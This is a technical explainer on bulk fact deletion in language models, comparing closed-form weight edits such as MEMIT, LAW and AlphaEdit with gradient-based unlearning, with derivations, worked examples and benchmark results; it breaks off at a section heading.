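# Deleting facts from language models in bulk: closed-form weight edits compared with gradient-based unlearning on cost, retained ability and leakage

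## What does it mean to delete thousands of facts, and how is success measured?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. In large language models the data is typically private, copyrighted or dangerous. Privacy law drives much of the demand, since the European Union's GDPR gives people a right to have personal data erased. A developer with thousands of facts to remove can use closed-form deletion, which computes a change to the model's weights with a matrix formula, or gradient-based unlearning, which continues training the model with an objective that pushes it away from the facts. The two methods must be scored carefully, because a ruined model can beat a carefully edited one on the most obvious test, which is whether the facts are gone.

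### What counts as a fact

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Inside the model each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Every layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP block computes

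$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,\gamma(h))$$

where $h$ is the incoming vector, $\gamma$ rescales it, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are weight matrices, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $m$ is what the block adds to the token's vector.

Closed-form methods edit the second matrix, $W_{out}$. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats this matrix as a memory. The input vector is a key, which encodes the subject of a sentence, and the output vector is a value, which encodes something the model has stored about that subject. The paper's method, MEMIT, rewrites the matrix in several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters).

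A model's weights get their first useful values in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Developers know exactly what a fine-tuning set contained, but usually have only a vague idea of where a given fact appeared in the pretraining text.

To delete facts in bulk, researchers write each one in a standard form, a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the triple (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak) into the sentence "James Gobbo resides in Toorak" and cut off the last word to get a prompt. If the model completes the prompt with "Toorak", the model contains the fact. Each triple covers only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate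 edits. A forget set (the facts the model is meant to lose) can therefore omit the reverse of every fact it includes.

### Deletion as a special case of editing

MEMIT was designed to change facts rather than remove them, but the two goals are similar. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by defining them side by side. Let $f_0$ be the original model and $f$ the changed model. For every question $x$ on the list, editing requires $f(x) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a new answer, while unlearning requires only $f(x) \neq y$, where $y$ is the old answer. For all other questions, both require $f(x) = f_0(x)$.

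Unlearning doesn't specify what the model should produce in place of a deleted fact, so an editing method has to choose a target. Wang and colleagues use the end-of-text token, which marks the end of a document, so that the model produces nothing after "The mother tongue of David is". Li and colleagues use a refusal such as "I don't know". LAW, the method Wang and colleagues propose, starts from the end-of-text edit and then optimizes the weights further, with no target answer, to disturb whatever the unwanted keys retrieve. The edited model can then state a falsehood confidently. In one sample output from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), a person's citizenship changes from Norway to Denmark, which counts as a successful deletion. Wang and colleagues argue that later instruction tuning could teach the model to admit ignorance, but they did not test this.

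### The measures

The simplest measure is residual accuracy, the share of facts the model answered correctly before deletion that it still answers correctly afterwards, so every model starts at 100%. Wang and colleagues let the model generate ten tokens and count a fact as retained if the old answer is among them. They also report QA-F1, a word-overlap score that drops when the answer is surrounded by extra words.

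Tests with sentence-length answers mostly use ROUGE, a family of scores that measure overlap with the old answer. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the old answer's words that appear in the output. ROUGE-L recall counts only the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order. Either score can be high when the fact is gone. If the old answer was "Her father was a baker", the output "Her father was a pilot" scores 0.8. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) documents this error on short factual answers, as well as the opposite error, where a correct answer in different words scores low. A model that never learned the facts can also score well above zero. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions about each, and put them to a Llama-2-7B model that had never seen any of this material. The model's ROUGE score was 0.36 before fine-tuning on the answers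 and 0.98 after, so a score around 0.36 can mean that a model knows none of the facts.

Retained utility is how well the model still performs outside the forget set. A retain-set score measures this with accuracy or ROUGE on questions whose answers should stay the same, and it depends heavily on which questions are chosen. TOFU has three groups of these questions, covering other invented authors, real authors, and general world facts. Maini and colleagues unlearned 5% of the data with gradient difference (training that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on a retain set). Scores fell furthest on the other invented authors, less on real ones, and hardly at all on world facts, so checking only world facts would have missed most of the damage.

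Standard benchmarks measure broader ability. Wang and colleagues average the scores on three of them: LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (choose the sensible ending) and ARC-Easy (school science questions). HellaSwag and ARC-Easy are multiple choice, almost always with four options, so guessing earns about 25% on each, compared with about zero on LAMBADA. A model with no ability left would therefore still average about 17%.

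Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Before any deletion, GPT2-XL has a perplexity of 10.63 on LAMBADA.

Paraphrase leakage is the rate of correct answers to reworded prompts about deleted facts, and it should be compared with the model's rate before deletion. Before deletion, GPT2-XL correctly answered 68% of the reworded prompts from zsRE (a question-answering dataset) and 46% of those from CounterFact (a collection of factual statements), even though it had answered every known fact correctly in the original wording. Leakage of 10% on CounterFact is therefore more than a fifth of the rate before deletion.

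None of these numbers directly measures what the weights contain. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tested 12 unlearning metrics on versions of Llama-3.2 1B that either had or lacked the target knowledge. A faithful metric should separate the two groups, and a robust one should not show knowledge returning when someone merely compresses the weights.

### Why a broken model gets full marks

Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 100 facts on a deletion list and about 90 of 100 control facts that should stay. Method A deletes most of the listed facts. Method B damages the weights so badly that the model answers every prompt with "the the the the".

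| Invented example | Listed facts still answered | Reworded listed facts answered | Control facts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Method A | 12 | 15 | 87 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B scores best on both forgetting and leakage, even though it has broken down. Researchers call this breakdown collapse, and it is common. When Wang and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent (training that only raises the loss on the forget set) to GPT-J, residual accuracy on zsRE was 0.0000, and accuracy on LAMBADA was also 0.0000, with perplexity above ten billion. They mark such models as destroyed and leave them out of the ranking, though they describe the criterion only as an overly high perplexity. Closed-form edits can also collapse. In one comparison on 40 factual questions, Li and colleagues found that gradient ascent had a ROUGE score of 0.00 on both the forget and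 retain sets, while MEMIT, a closed-form method, scored 0.02 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set.

Scores based on probabilities can hide the same failure. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J by fine-tuning and got 99.4% efficacy, the share of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the true one. But the model's output had become so repetitive that they call it a complete generation failure.

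Researchers guard against this in several ways. Li and colleagues add one minus the forget-set ROUGE to the retain-set ROUGE, so a perfect deletion scores 2, while a collapsed model and an unedited model both score 1. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of nine retained-utility numbers, which is low if any one of them is near zero. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) adds a tenth number to that mean, a classifier's estimate of how free of gibberish the replies to forget-set questions are. This catches a model that writes normally elsewhere but produces gibberish on the deleted topics. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a second language model to flag gibberish separately from correctness, so a coherent refusal or a coherent wrong answer passes.

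### How big is a forget set?

Researchers can delete only facts that the model has learned, so Wang and colleagues first test it on every fact on the list and keep only those it gets right, the known facts. This makes their datasets much smaller.

| Dataset | Total facts | Known to GPT2-XL | Known to GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 19,086 | 1,212 (6%) | 1,951 (10%) |
| CounterFact | 20,877 | 3,680 (18%) | 5,702 (27%) |
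| Wiki-Latest | 332,036 | 26,896 (8%) | 40,182 (12%) |

Wiki-Latest, a dataset built from Wikipedia, contains 332,036 facts, but only 26,896 or 40,182 of them are deleted in practice. The number also depends on the model, since larger models usually store more of the facts.

Other work reports the amount deleted as a percentage. The forget sets in TOFU are 1, 5 or 10% of the fine-tuning data, but that is only 2, 10 or 20 authors, or at most 400 questions. The portion of Wiki-Latest used for GPT2-XL is 67 times as large. Li and colleagues delete between 20 and 80 questions, but 80 is more than a third of the 217 in their factual dataset. These percentages show how much of a small dataset is deleted, but little about how well a method works on thousands of separate facts.

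Running text, such as news articles or books, may not come with a list of facts to count, so its natural unit is the training token. Gradient training processes the same amount of text whether it is given 3,000 ten-token sentences or one 30,000-token passage from a novel, but only the sentences come with 3,000 separate answers to check.

### One batch or many requests

A batch deletion handles the whole list at once. In sequential deletion, also called continual unlearning, requests arrive over time and each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) splits the 400 TOFU questions into five sequential rounds of 80, on the reasoning that errors too small to matter in one round can add up over several. In the task defined by *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), each new deletion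 must also leave the earlier ones in force without access to the data they targeted.

The damage from successive deletions adds up. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B and found that a single-shot removal did little harm, but performance on both forget and retain data declined rapidly after only 25 sequential requests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a tighter comparison by holding the degree of forgetting roughly equal, and still found that a deletion reduced utility more when it was part of a sequence than when it was made alone.

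*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a variant of negative preference optimization (a bounded form of gradient ascent) on four consecutive requests to unlearn news text. After the first request, the retained-knowledge score was 0.475 and the forgetting score was 0.556. After the fourth, retained knowledge had fallen to 0.298 while forgetting had risen to a perfect 1.000, so judging by forgetting alone would have made the method appear to improve.

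Among closed-form methods, Meng and colleagues found that ROME, which edits one fact at a time, began to degrade at 32 edits, while its successor MEMIT handled 10,000 in one batch. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of batching. Still, a good result on one batch of 10,000 facts is poor evidence that a method can handle 10,000 separate requests. Actual use will probably fall between these two cases. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that developers will collect requests and process them in periodic rounds, since updating a model for each one is impractical.

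### The standard that large studies cannot use

In principle, the standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning as producing a model statistically identical to that one. Approximate unlearning, which covers every method compared here, aims only for similar behaviour.

TOFU reduces the compute needed to compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. Its questions are about fictitious authors, so a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning set. A "retain model" fine-tuned only on the authors outside the forget set therefore serves as the baseline. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of these ratios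 in the unlearned model with that in the retain model. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the two. This standard penalizes too much forgetting as well as too little. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports baselines whose forget-set ROUGE fell well below the retrained model's, and interprets this as a sign of mostly nonsensical output.

Wiki-Latest has no comparable reference model. GPT2-XL and GPT-J learned its facts in pretraining, so building one would require finding and removing every passage that states or implies any of tens of thousands of facts, then pretraining again. Wang and colleagues instead compare against the original model and treat zero residual accuracy as the goal.

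That goal is probably too strict for some facts. One of their prompts asks which language Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes. The answer is Portuguese, which a model that had never read about him might well guess from his name.

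## How does a matrix formula delete many facts at once?

MEMIT deletes a list of facts by giving each one a new target, then using a formula to compute one change per weight matrix that moves all the facts towards their targets. Each of these matrices is the $W_{out}$ of an MLP block, and $W_0$ below is its value before the edit. Only part of the procedure is closed form, because the targets usually come from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whichever direction lowers an error.

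### Finding the keys and the targets

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They took 501 true statements that GPT-J completed correctly and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Then they restored one internal vector at a time to its clean value and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Restoring a vector at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, and in the early layers much of that effect depended on the MLP blocks. This dependence faded after layer 8, so the method edits layers 3 to 8. Editing attention blocks or late-layer MLP blocks gave considerably worse results.

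A fact's key is the vector that enters $W_0$ at that last subject token. Meng and colleagues average it over several prompts that put random text before the name. GPT-J processes text from left to right, and the relation comes after the name, so the relation cannot influence the key. Every fact about James Gobbo, such as his residence or birthplace, therefore has essentially the same key.

The target takes more work. Suppose the model should produce the end-of-text token after "The mother tongue of David is". MEMIT leaves the weights alone at this stage and looks for a vector $\delta_i$ that makes this output likely when added to the model's state at the last subject token in layer 8:

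$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \Pr\left[o_i \mid x_j \oplus p_i;\ h_i + \delta\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the prompt, $o_i$ the wanted output, $x_j$ one of $P$ random prefixes and $h_i$ the original state. For GPT-J, the search runs for 25 steps per fact, and $\delta_i$ may be at most three quarters as long as $h_i$. The edited weights should produce the state $z_i = h_i + \delta_i$. This search took most of the running time in Meng and colleagues' largest test.

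Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe MEMIT and related methods as two-step fine-tuning, in which gradient descent finds the target and least squares then sets the weights. They found that gradient descent overshoots. GPT2-XL assigned an average probability of 0.39 to facts learned in pretraining, but 0.65 to facts inserted with MEMIT and 0.98 to facts inserted with AlphaEdit. They therefore stopped gradient descent as soon as the wanted token became the most probable, and left the matrix formula unchanged. After 10,000 sequential edits to Llama3-8B, early stopping raised AlphaEdit's success rate from 72.7% to 88.4%. These edits inserted facts, but a deletion with an end-of-text target uses the same gradient descent step, so a poor result from a "closed-form" deletion may have little to do with the closed-form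 step.

### Deriving the weight change

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that a layer already uses, and the columns of $V$ the values it should return for them. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining set $W_0$ to the matrix that maps $K$ to $V$ with the smallest squared error. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

$$W_0 KK^T = VK^T$$

The forget set adds keys $K_e$ with target values $V_e$. The edited matrix $W_0 + \Delta$ should fit the old and the new pairs together, so it minimizes

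$$\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \|(W_0+\Delta)K_e - V_e\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Setting the derivative to zero again gives

$$(W_0+\Delta)(KK^T + K_eK_e^T) = VK^T + V_eK_e^T$$

Subtracting the equation for $W_0$ removes $V$:

$$\Delta(KK^T + K_eK_e^T) = (V_e - W_0K_e)K_e^T$$

Write $R = V_e - W_0K_e$ for the residual, which is the movement each fact still needs. Then

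$$\Delta = RK_e^T\,(KK^T + K_eK_e^T)^{-1}$$

The product $RK_e^T$ links each movement to the key that should trigger it. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the weight change along directions that are heavily used in ordinary text.

The assumption about pretraining is doubtful, since nobody trains a transformer by solving a least-squares problem for each layer. But the formula does not need it. Gupta and colleagues write the objective with a penalty on any change to the layer's current outputs, $\|\Delta K\|^2$, in place of the error against the unknown values $V$, and minimizing that version gives the same $\Delta$. What the formula does need is $KK^T$, the key covariance. No one can list every key a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues run 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the model, record the inputs to the layer and set

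$$KK^T = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

where the expectation is the average over the recorded keys and $\lambda$ is a number the developer chooses.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, so the layer returns whatever key it receives, and let

$$KK^T = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary text uses the first direction four times as heavily as the second.

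An unwanted fact has the key $(0,1)$ and the target $(1,0)$. The layer currently returns $(0,1)$, so the residual is $(1,-1)$, and the formula gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\0&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited layer returns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for this key, which is half way to the target.

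If the fact instead has the key $(1,0)$ and the target $(0,1)$, the matrix to invert has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, and the output moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8, 0.2)$, one fifth of the way to the target. The requested change is as large as before, but ordinary text uses this direction more, so the formula applies less of it. For a single key $k$, the output moves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way, where $s = k^T(KK^T)^{-1}k$.

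If three facts share the key $(0,1)$ and the target $(1,0)$, then $K_eK_e^T$ contributes 3 instead of 1, and the output moves three quarters of the way to the target, reaching $(0.75, 0.25)$. Deletions with the same key and target therefore strengthen one another. They also shift the output for anything else stored under that key by the same amount, because a matrix returns only one output for each input. Outputs for similar keys shift too. After the single edit above, the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ shifts by $(0.4,-0.4)$, which is 80% of the shift for the unwanted fact.

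MEMIT takes its keys from the subject alone, so deleting James Gobbo's residence also changes what the edited layers add to the model's state when it is asked about his birthplace. The model may still recall the birthplace, because later layers might read it from a part of the state that barely changed. But the published search for $\delta_i$ has no term that protects it.

The formula was designed to insert new facts, which are absent from $K$. When it is used for deletion, the unwanted fact is already in $K$, so the formula penalizes changes to the output it is supposed to change. In the example, if the 1 in $KK^T$ came entirely from the unwanted fact, subtracting it before computing $\Delta$ would let the output reach the target. One fact adds very little to a covariance estimated from 100,000 samples, so the effect is probably small for most of a forget set.

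### The covariance weight and the spread over layers

The weight $\lambda$ behaves like a count of ordinary keys, so at 15,000, the value Meng and colleagues use for GPT-J, the formula weighs the forget set against the equivalent of 15,000 typical keys. Doubling $\lambda$ in the example changes $KK^T$ to 8 and 2, and the single edit on $(0,1)$ then covers a third of the distance instead of half. When Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on GPT-J, fewer edits likewise took effect, while fluency and the accuracy of answers about similar subjects kept improving. The combined score peaked at a $\lambda$ of around 10,000.

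Wang and colleagues used much higher values of $\lambda$. On GPT2-XL they set it to 20,000 for zsRE and CounterFact and to 100,000 for Wiki-Latest. On GPT-J they used 50,000 for zsRE and 100,000 for the other two. They report that these settings gave good deletion with little loss on benchmarks. However, $\lambda$ did not rise in proportion to the size of the forget set. On GPT2-XL the formula had about 16 ordinary keys for every unwanted fact in zsRE, but fewer than 4 in Wiki-Latest. Any comparison of their MEMIT results across datasets therefore mixes the effect of the number of facts with the effect of $\lambda$.

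MEMIT spreads the change across layers 3 to 8. It measures how far the state at layer 8 is from the target $z_i$, then edits layer 3 to cover one sixth of that distance. It edits layer 4 to cover one fifth of the remaining distance, and so on, until layer 8 covers all that is left. If every edit covered its share exactly, each layer would contribute a sixth of the original distance.

Layers usually fall short of their share of the change, as the worked example shows, but this schedule compensates. If each of the six layers covered only half its share, and the intermediate layers passed the change through unaltered, the total movement would still be about 77%. The developer must measure again after each edit for this to work, because changing layer 3 alters the inputs to layer 4. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restates the method for a different kind of language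 model and keeps this step, recomputing the keys and the remaining residual after every layer. Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers improved the success of edits on both the original and reworded prompts, and better preserved similar facts.

### LAW pushes facts away without a target

Wang and colleagues object to the end-of-text target because it makes the model learn a new association for every fact being deleted, which uses some of its limited capacity. They start instead from the idea of refitting the matrix to only the pairs that remain once the unwanted keys $K_w$ and their original values $V_w$ are removed.

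That problem has a closed-form solution in principle, but Wang and colleagues point out that it requires values nobody can recover from a trained model. A little algebra, which they do not give, shows how completely the solution depends on them:

$$\Delta = -(V_w - W_0K_w)\,K_w^T\,(KK^T - K_wK_w^T)^{-1}$$

The weight change $\Delta$ is proportional to the gap between the values from pretraining and the layer's current outputs. If a developer fills in the missing $V_w$ with the current outputs $W_0K_w$, the gap is zero and so is $\Delta$. Dropping a fact from the list of things to fit does not change a matrix that already fits it, so deletion requires target values that differ from the current outputs.

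LAW supplies the push by subtracting a term that rewards disturbance to the unwanted keys. With the current outputs standing in for $V_w$, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta K\|^2 - \gamma\,\|\Delta K_w\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. Wang and colleagues say this balance is hard to strike, and the algebra explains why. Both terms grow with the square of $\Delta$. If $\gamma$ is small enough that the first term always outweighs the second, the best change is none at all. If it is larger, doubling a good change quadruples its advantage, and the objective improves without limit. They therefore replace the balance with a cap:

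$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta K_w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta$$

The change should disturb the layer's outputs for unwanted keys as much as possible while keeping the disturbance for ordinary keys within the limit set by $\beta$. The denominator measures the size of the keys, not the outputs, so a $\beta$ of 0.2 does not mean that ordinary outputs change by 20%.

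LAW's close relation to MEMIT makes it easy to class as closed form, but that label is wrong. Wang and colleagues state that their objective "necessitates optimization rather than relying on a closed-form solution". The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Run MEMIT with end-of-text targets to get a starting change $\Delta_0$ for each layer.
2. Compute $\beta_0$, the disturbance that $\Delta_0$ causes to ordinary keys, and set the cap to $\beta = 1.1\beta_0$, so that the optimizer has 10% more room than MEMIT used.
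3. Optimize the change in the first edited layer to disturb the unwanted keys.
4. Before moving to the next layer, ask the model about the facts again, drop those it no longer answers correctly, and optimize only for the rest.

The keys in step 3 differ from MEMIT's. For "ChatGPT is developed by", Wang and colleagues take the key at the final word, "by", where the vector can reflect both the subject and the relation. This could let LAW delete the fact about a company's founder without disturbing the fact about its address. LAW therefore also starts from a change computed for one token position and then improves it at another. Causal tracing supported MLP edits at the last subject token, and Wang and colleagues did not vary the token in their ablations (tests that alter one part of a method at a time).

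### What the LAW objective rewards

Wang and colleagues do not work out which change maximizes their objective. For one layer with a fixed set of keys, standard linear algebra gives the answer. Write $C = KK^T$ and $D = K_wK_w^T$, and let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the rows of $\Delta$ written as column vectors. The objective is the sum of $a_j^TDa_j$, and the cap limits the sum of $a_j^TCa_j$. Each row thus buys disturbance to unwanted keys at a price in disturbance to ordinary ones. The best rate any row can get is $\mu_1$, the largest number $\mu$ for which some vector $q$ satisfies

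$$Dq = \mu Cq$$

The vector that achieves it, $q_1$, is the top generalized eigenvector. Nothing in the objective rewards variety, so the optimum spends the entire allowance at the best rate. Every row becomes a multiple of $q_1$, and

$$\Delta = u\,q_1^T$$

for some vector $u$ whose length uses up the cap and whose direction makes no difference to the score. This is a rank-one change (unless several directions tie for the best rate). It responds to a single direction in the space of keys, and an unwanted fact moves only in so far as its key points along that direction.

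In the two-input layer, suppose the forget set contains the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with $KK^T$ as before and $\beta = 0.2$, which allows a total disturbance of 1 to ordinary keys. Using all of it on the second direction shifts the output for $(0,1)$ by a length of 1 and leaves the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged, for a score of 1. Shifting both outputs equally would score only 0.4. MEMIT, given the same two keys, moves one fact halfway to its target and the other a fifth of the way. A least-squares fit can always reduce its error by moving a fact that has not moved yet, whereas LAW's objective increases just as much when an already ruined fact is pushed further.

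When a forget set has thousands of facts about different subjects, a rank-one change would probably disturb few of them. It could disturb many if their keys shared a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, which could happen if every prompt had the same unusual wording.

This may explain a failure in Wang and colleagues' ablations. They compared starting the optimizer from small random numbers with starting it from MEMIT's solution, using $\beta = 0.2$ in both cases. On zsRE with GPT2-XL, residual accuracy was 0.8845 from the random start and 0.0008 from the MEMIT start. MEMIT alone had already reached 0.0462, so most of the deletion comes from the starting point.

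| LAW on GPT2-XL | zsRE: residual accuracy | zsRE: benchmark average | CounterFact: residual accuracy | CounterFact: benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1.0000 | 0.5105 | 1.0000 | 0.5105 |
| Random start, β = 0.2 | 0.8845 | 0.5063 | 0.9158 | 0.5065 |
| MEMIT start, β = 0.1 | 0.0198 | 0.5100 | 0.4318 | 0.5062 |
| MEMIT start, β = 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.4784 | 0.1258 | 0.4827 |
| MEMIT start, β = 0.5 | 0.0000 | 0.3753 | 0.0242 | 0.3851 |
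| MEMIT start, β = 1.05β₀ | 0.0074 | 0.5112 | 0.1266 | 0.4910 |
| MEMIT start, β = 1.1β₀ | 0.0050 | 0.5105 | 0.1091 | 0.4881 |
| MEMIT start, β = 1.2β₀ | 0.0008 | 0.5088 | 0.0965 | 0.4774 |
| MEMIT start, β = 1.5β₀ | 0.0000 | 0.5010 | 0.0655 | 0.4602 |

The one-layer problem is non-convex, as Wang and colleagues say, but it has no inferior local optima, meaning points that beat their neighbours but are worse than the best solution. From every stationary point that is not a best solution, some direction still improves the score. Their suggestion that the random start got stuck in a local optimum therefore does not fit this problem. It remains plausible that the optimizer stopped long before it finished, because it started from very small numbers, or that it headed for the concentrated solution, which scores well on the objective and leaves most facts alone.

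If the concentrated solution is the cause, starting from MEMIT works because the optimizer stays close to MEMIT's more evenly spread change, and running LAW for longer would bring some deleted facts back. Plotting residual accuracy and the rank of $\Delta$ against the number of optimization steps would test this. The accuracy, word overlap and benchmark scores reported in the ablations cannot settle the question. The real procedure also differs from the one-layer problem because it edits several layers in turn and changes the list of facts between layers.

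The table favours tying the cap to MEMIT's own disturbance. On zsRE, $1.2\beta_0$ and a constant 0.2 leave the same residual accuracy, but the constant costs three points of benchmark average and the relative cap costs almost nothing. On CounterFact, $1.1\beta_0$ deletes more than 0.2 and retains more too. A constant takes no account of how different the layers are, whereas $\beta_0$ gives each layer a limit suited to it. Raising the cap always deletes more, at a price that depends on the dataset. Going from $1.05\beta_0$ to $1.5\beta_0$ removes the last 0.7% of zsRE facts for about one point of benchmark average. On CounterFact the same step costs three points and still leaves 6.6% of the facts. (These are single figures without error bars, and the paper's tables disagree slightly with one another. For $1.1\beta_0$ on CounterFact the appendix has 0.1155 instead of 0.1091.)

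Dropping a fact's key from $K_w$ as soon as the model has lost the fact also helps. On GPT2-XL, this lowered residual accuracy from 0.0322 to 0.0058 on zsRE, from 0.1345 to 0.1091 on CounterFact and from 0.2398 to 0.1926 on Wiki-Latest. In the Wiki-Latest case, LAMBADA accuracy also fell, from 0.4788 to 0.4657. The derivation suggests that without this step, each layer could use its allowance on facts that an earlier layer had already removed. Once those keys leave $K_w$, the best direction changes and the next layer's edit targets the remaining facts.

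### AlphaEdit forbids changes instead of penalizing them

MEMIT allows an edit to change the layer's outputs for ordinary keys somewhat if this helps the edits enough. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent such changes by making the weight change $\Delta$ respond only to the null space of the preserved keys $K$, meaning the directions in which those keys have no component. Then $\Delta K = 0$, and the layer's output for every preserved key stays exactly the same.

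To find these directions, Fang and colleagues collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, compute $KK^T$ and split it into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the preserved keys use it. They keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection

$$P = \hat U\hat U^T$$

Multiplying a change by $P$ removes every part of it that responds to the heavily used directions. The penalty on $\|\Delta K\|^2$ is then unnecessary, and the remaining problem again has a formula for its solution:

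$$\Delta = RK_e^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_eK_e^TP + I)^{-1}$$

Here $K_p$ holds the keys from earlier batches of edits, which the method protects with an ordinary penalty. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the change. The residual still depends on target vectors found by gradient descent, as in MEMIT. Because $P$ does not depend on the facts being edited, a developer can compute it once and reuse it.

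AlphaEdit could not change anything in the two-input example, because ordinary text uses both directions and the null space is empty. If we add a third direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001, low enough to count as unused, AlphaEdit can use the third component of an unwanted fact's key $(0,1,1)$ to move its output halfway to the target. The output for an ordinary key $(0,1,0)$ does not move. But some ordinary keys have a small third component, since the eigenvalue is not exactly zero, and the output for a key such as $(0,1,0.03)$ moves by 1.5% of the residual.

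Real models have the same problem, because a hundred thousand keys will normally have at least a small component in every direction of the layer's input, which leaves no exact null space. Fang and colleagues therefore treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, so the guarantee is only approximate. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far the outputs for preserved keys drifted on Llama3-8B. The drift under AlphaEdit grew with the number of edits and often exceeded the drift under MEMIT.

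In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that the projection $P$ also goes out of date. AlphaEdit computes it from the original model and never updates it, so facts edited earlier stay in the space that later edits can change. Only the penalty on $K_p$ protects those facts, and as that term grows, it constrains new edits more. EvoEdit instead removes the directions used by each batch from the projection before starting the next batch.

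Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code and obtained nearly the same editing scores after 2,000 edits. When they continued to 10,000, performance held up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. Even at 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B's score for keeping correct answers about similar subjects fell from 89.5 to 69.0. This fall is consistent with the mathematics, which protects only the sampled keys and not a neighbouring fact whose key resembles an edited one.

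It is also unclear how much the projection itself contributes. Dividing by the key covariance already steers MEMIT towards little-used directions. In the three-direction example, MEMIT's change would respond a thousand times more strongly to the third direction than to the second. AlphaEdit also differs from MEMIT in its penalty on the size of the change, and a developer has to pick the eigenvalue cutoff. *FisherEdit* (2026) treats the projection, the penalty and the cutoff as candidate explanations for AlphaEdit's ability to preserve other knowledge.

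Fang and colleagues tested insertion, and a hard constraint may suit deletion less well. The model already stores the fact to be deleted, so much of the fact's key may lie in the directions that AlphaEdit protects, and the projection discards that part. CounterFact edits also concern real subjects that appeared often in the model's training data, so AlphaEdit's success on them suggests that enough of the key usually survives.

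## How do gradient ascent, NPO and refusal fine-tuning delete the same facts?

Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) and refusal fine-tuning are all gradient-based, so the developer doesn't have to find keys, estimate a covariance or choose layers. The training data is the forget-set questions with their answers, usually alongside a retain set, and each small step can change every weight in the model. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general problem as minimizing

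$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\ell_f(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\ell_r(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer, and $\lambda$ the weight on the retain set. (This $\lambda$, and the $\beta$ below, have nothing to do with the same letters in MEMIT and LAW.) The retain loss $\ell_r$ is typically the ordinary prediction loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, so the methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$.

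### One step on one fact

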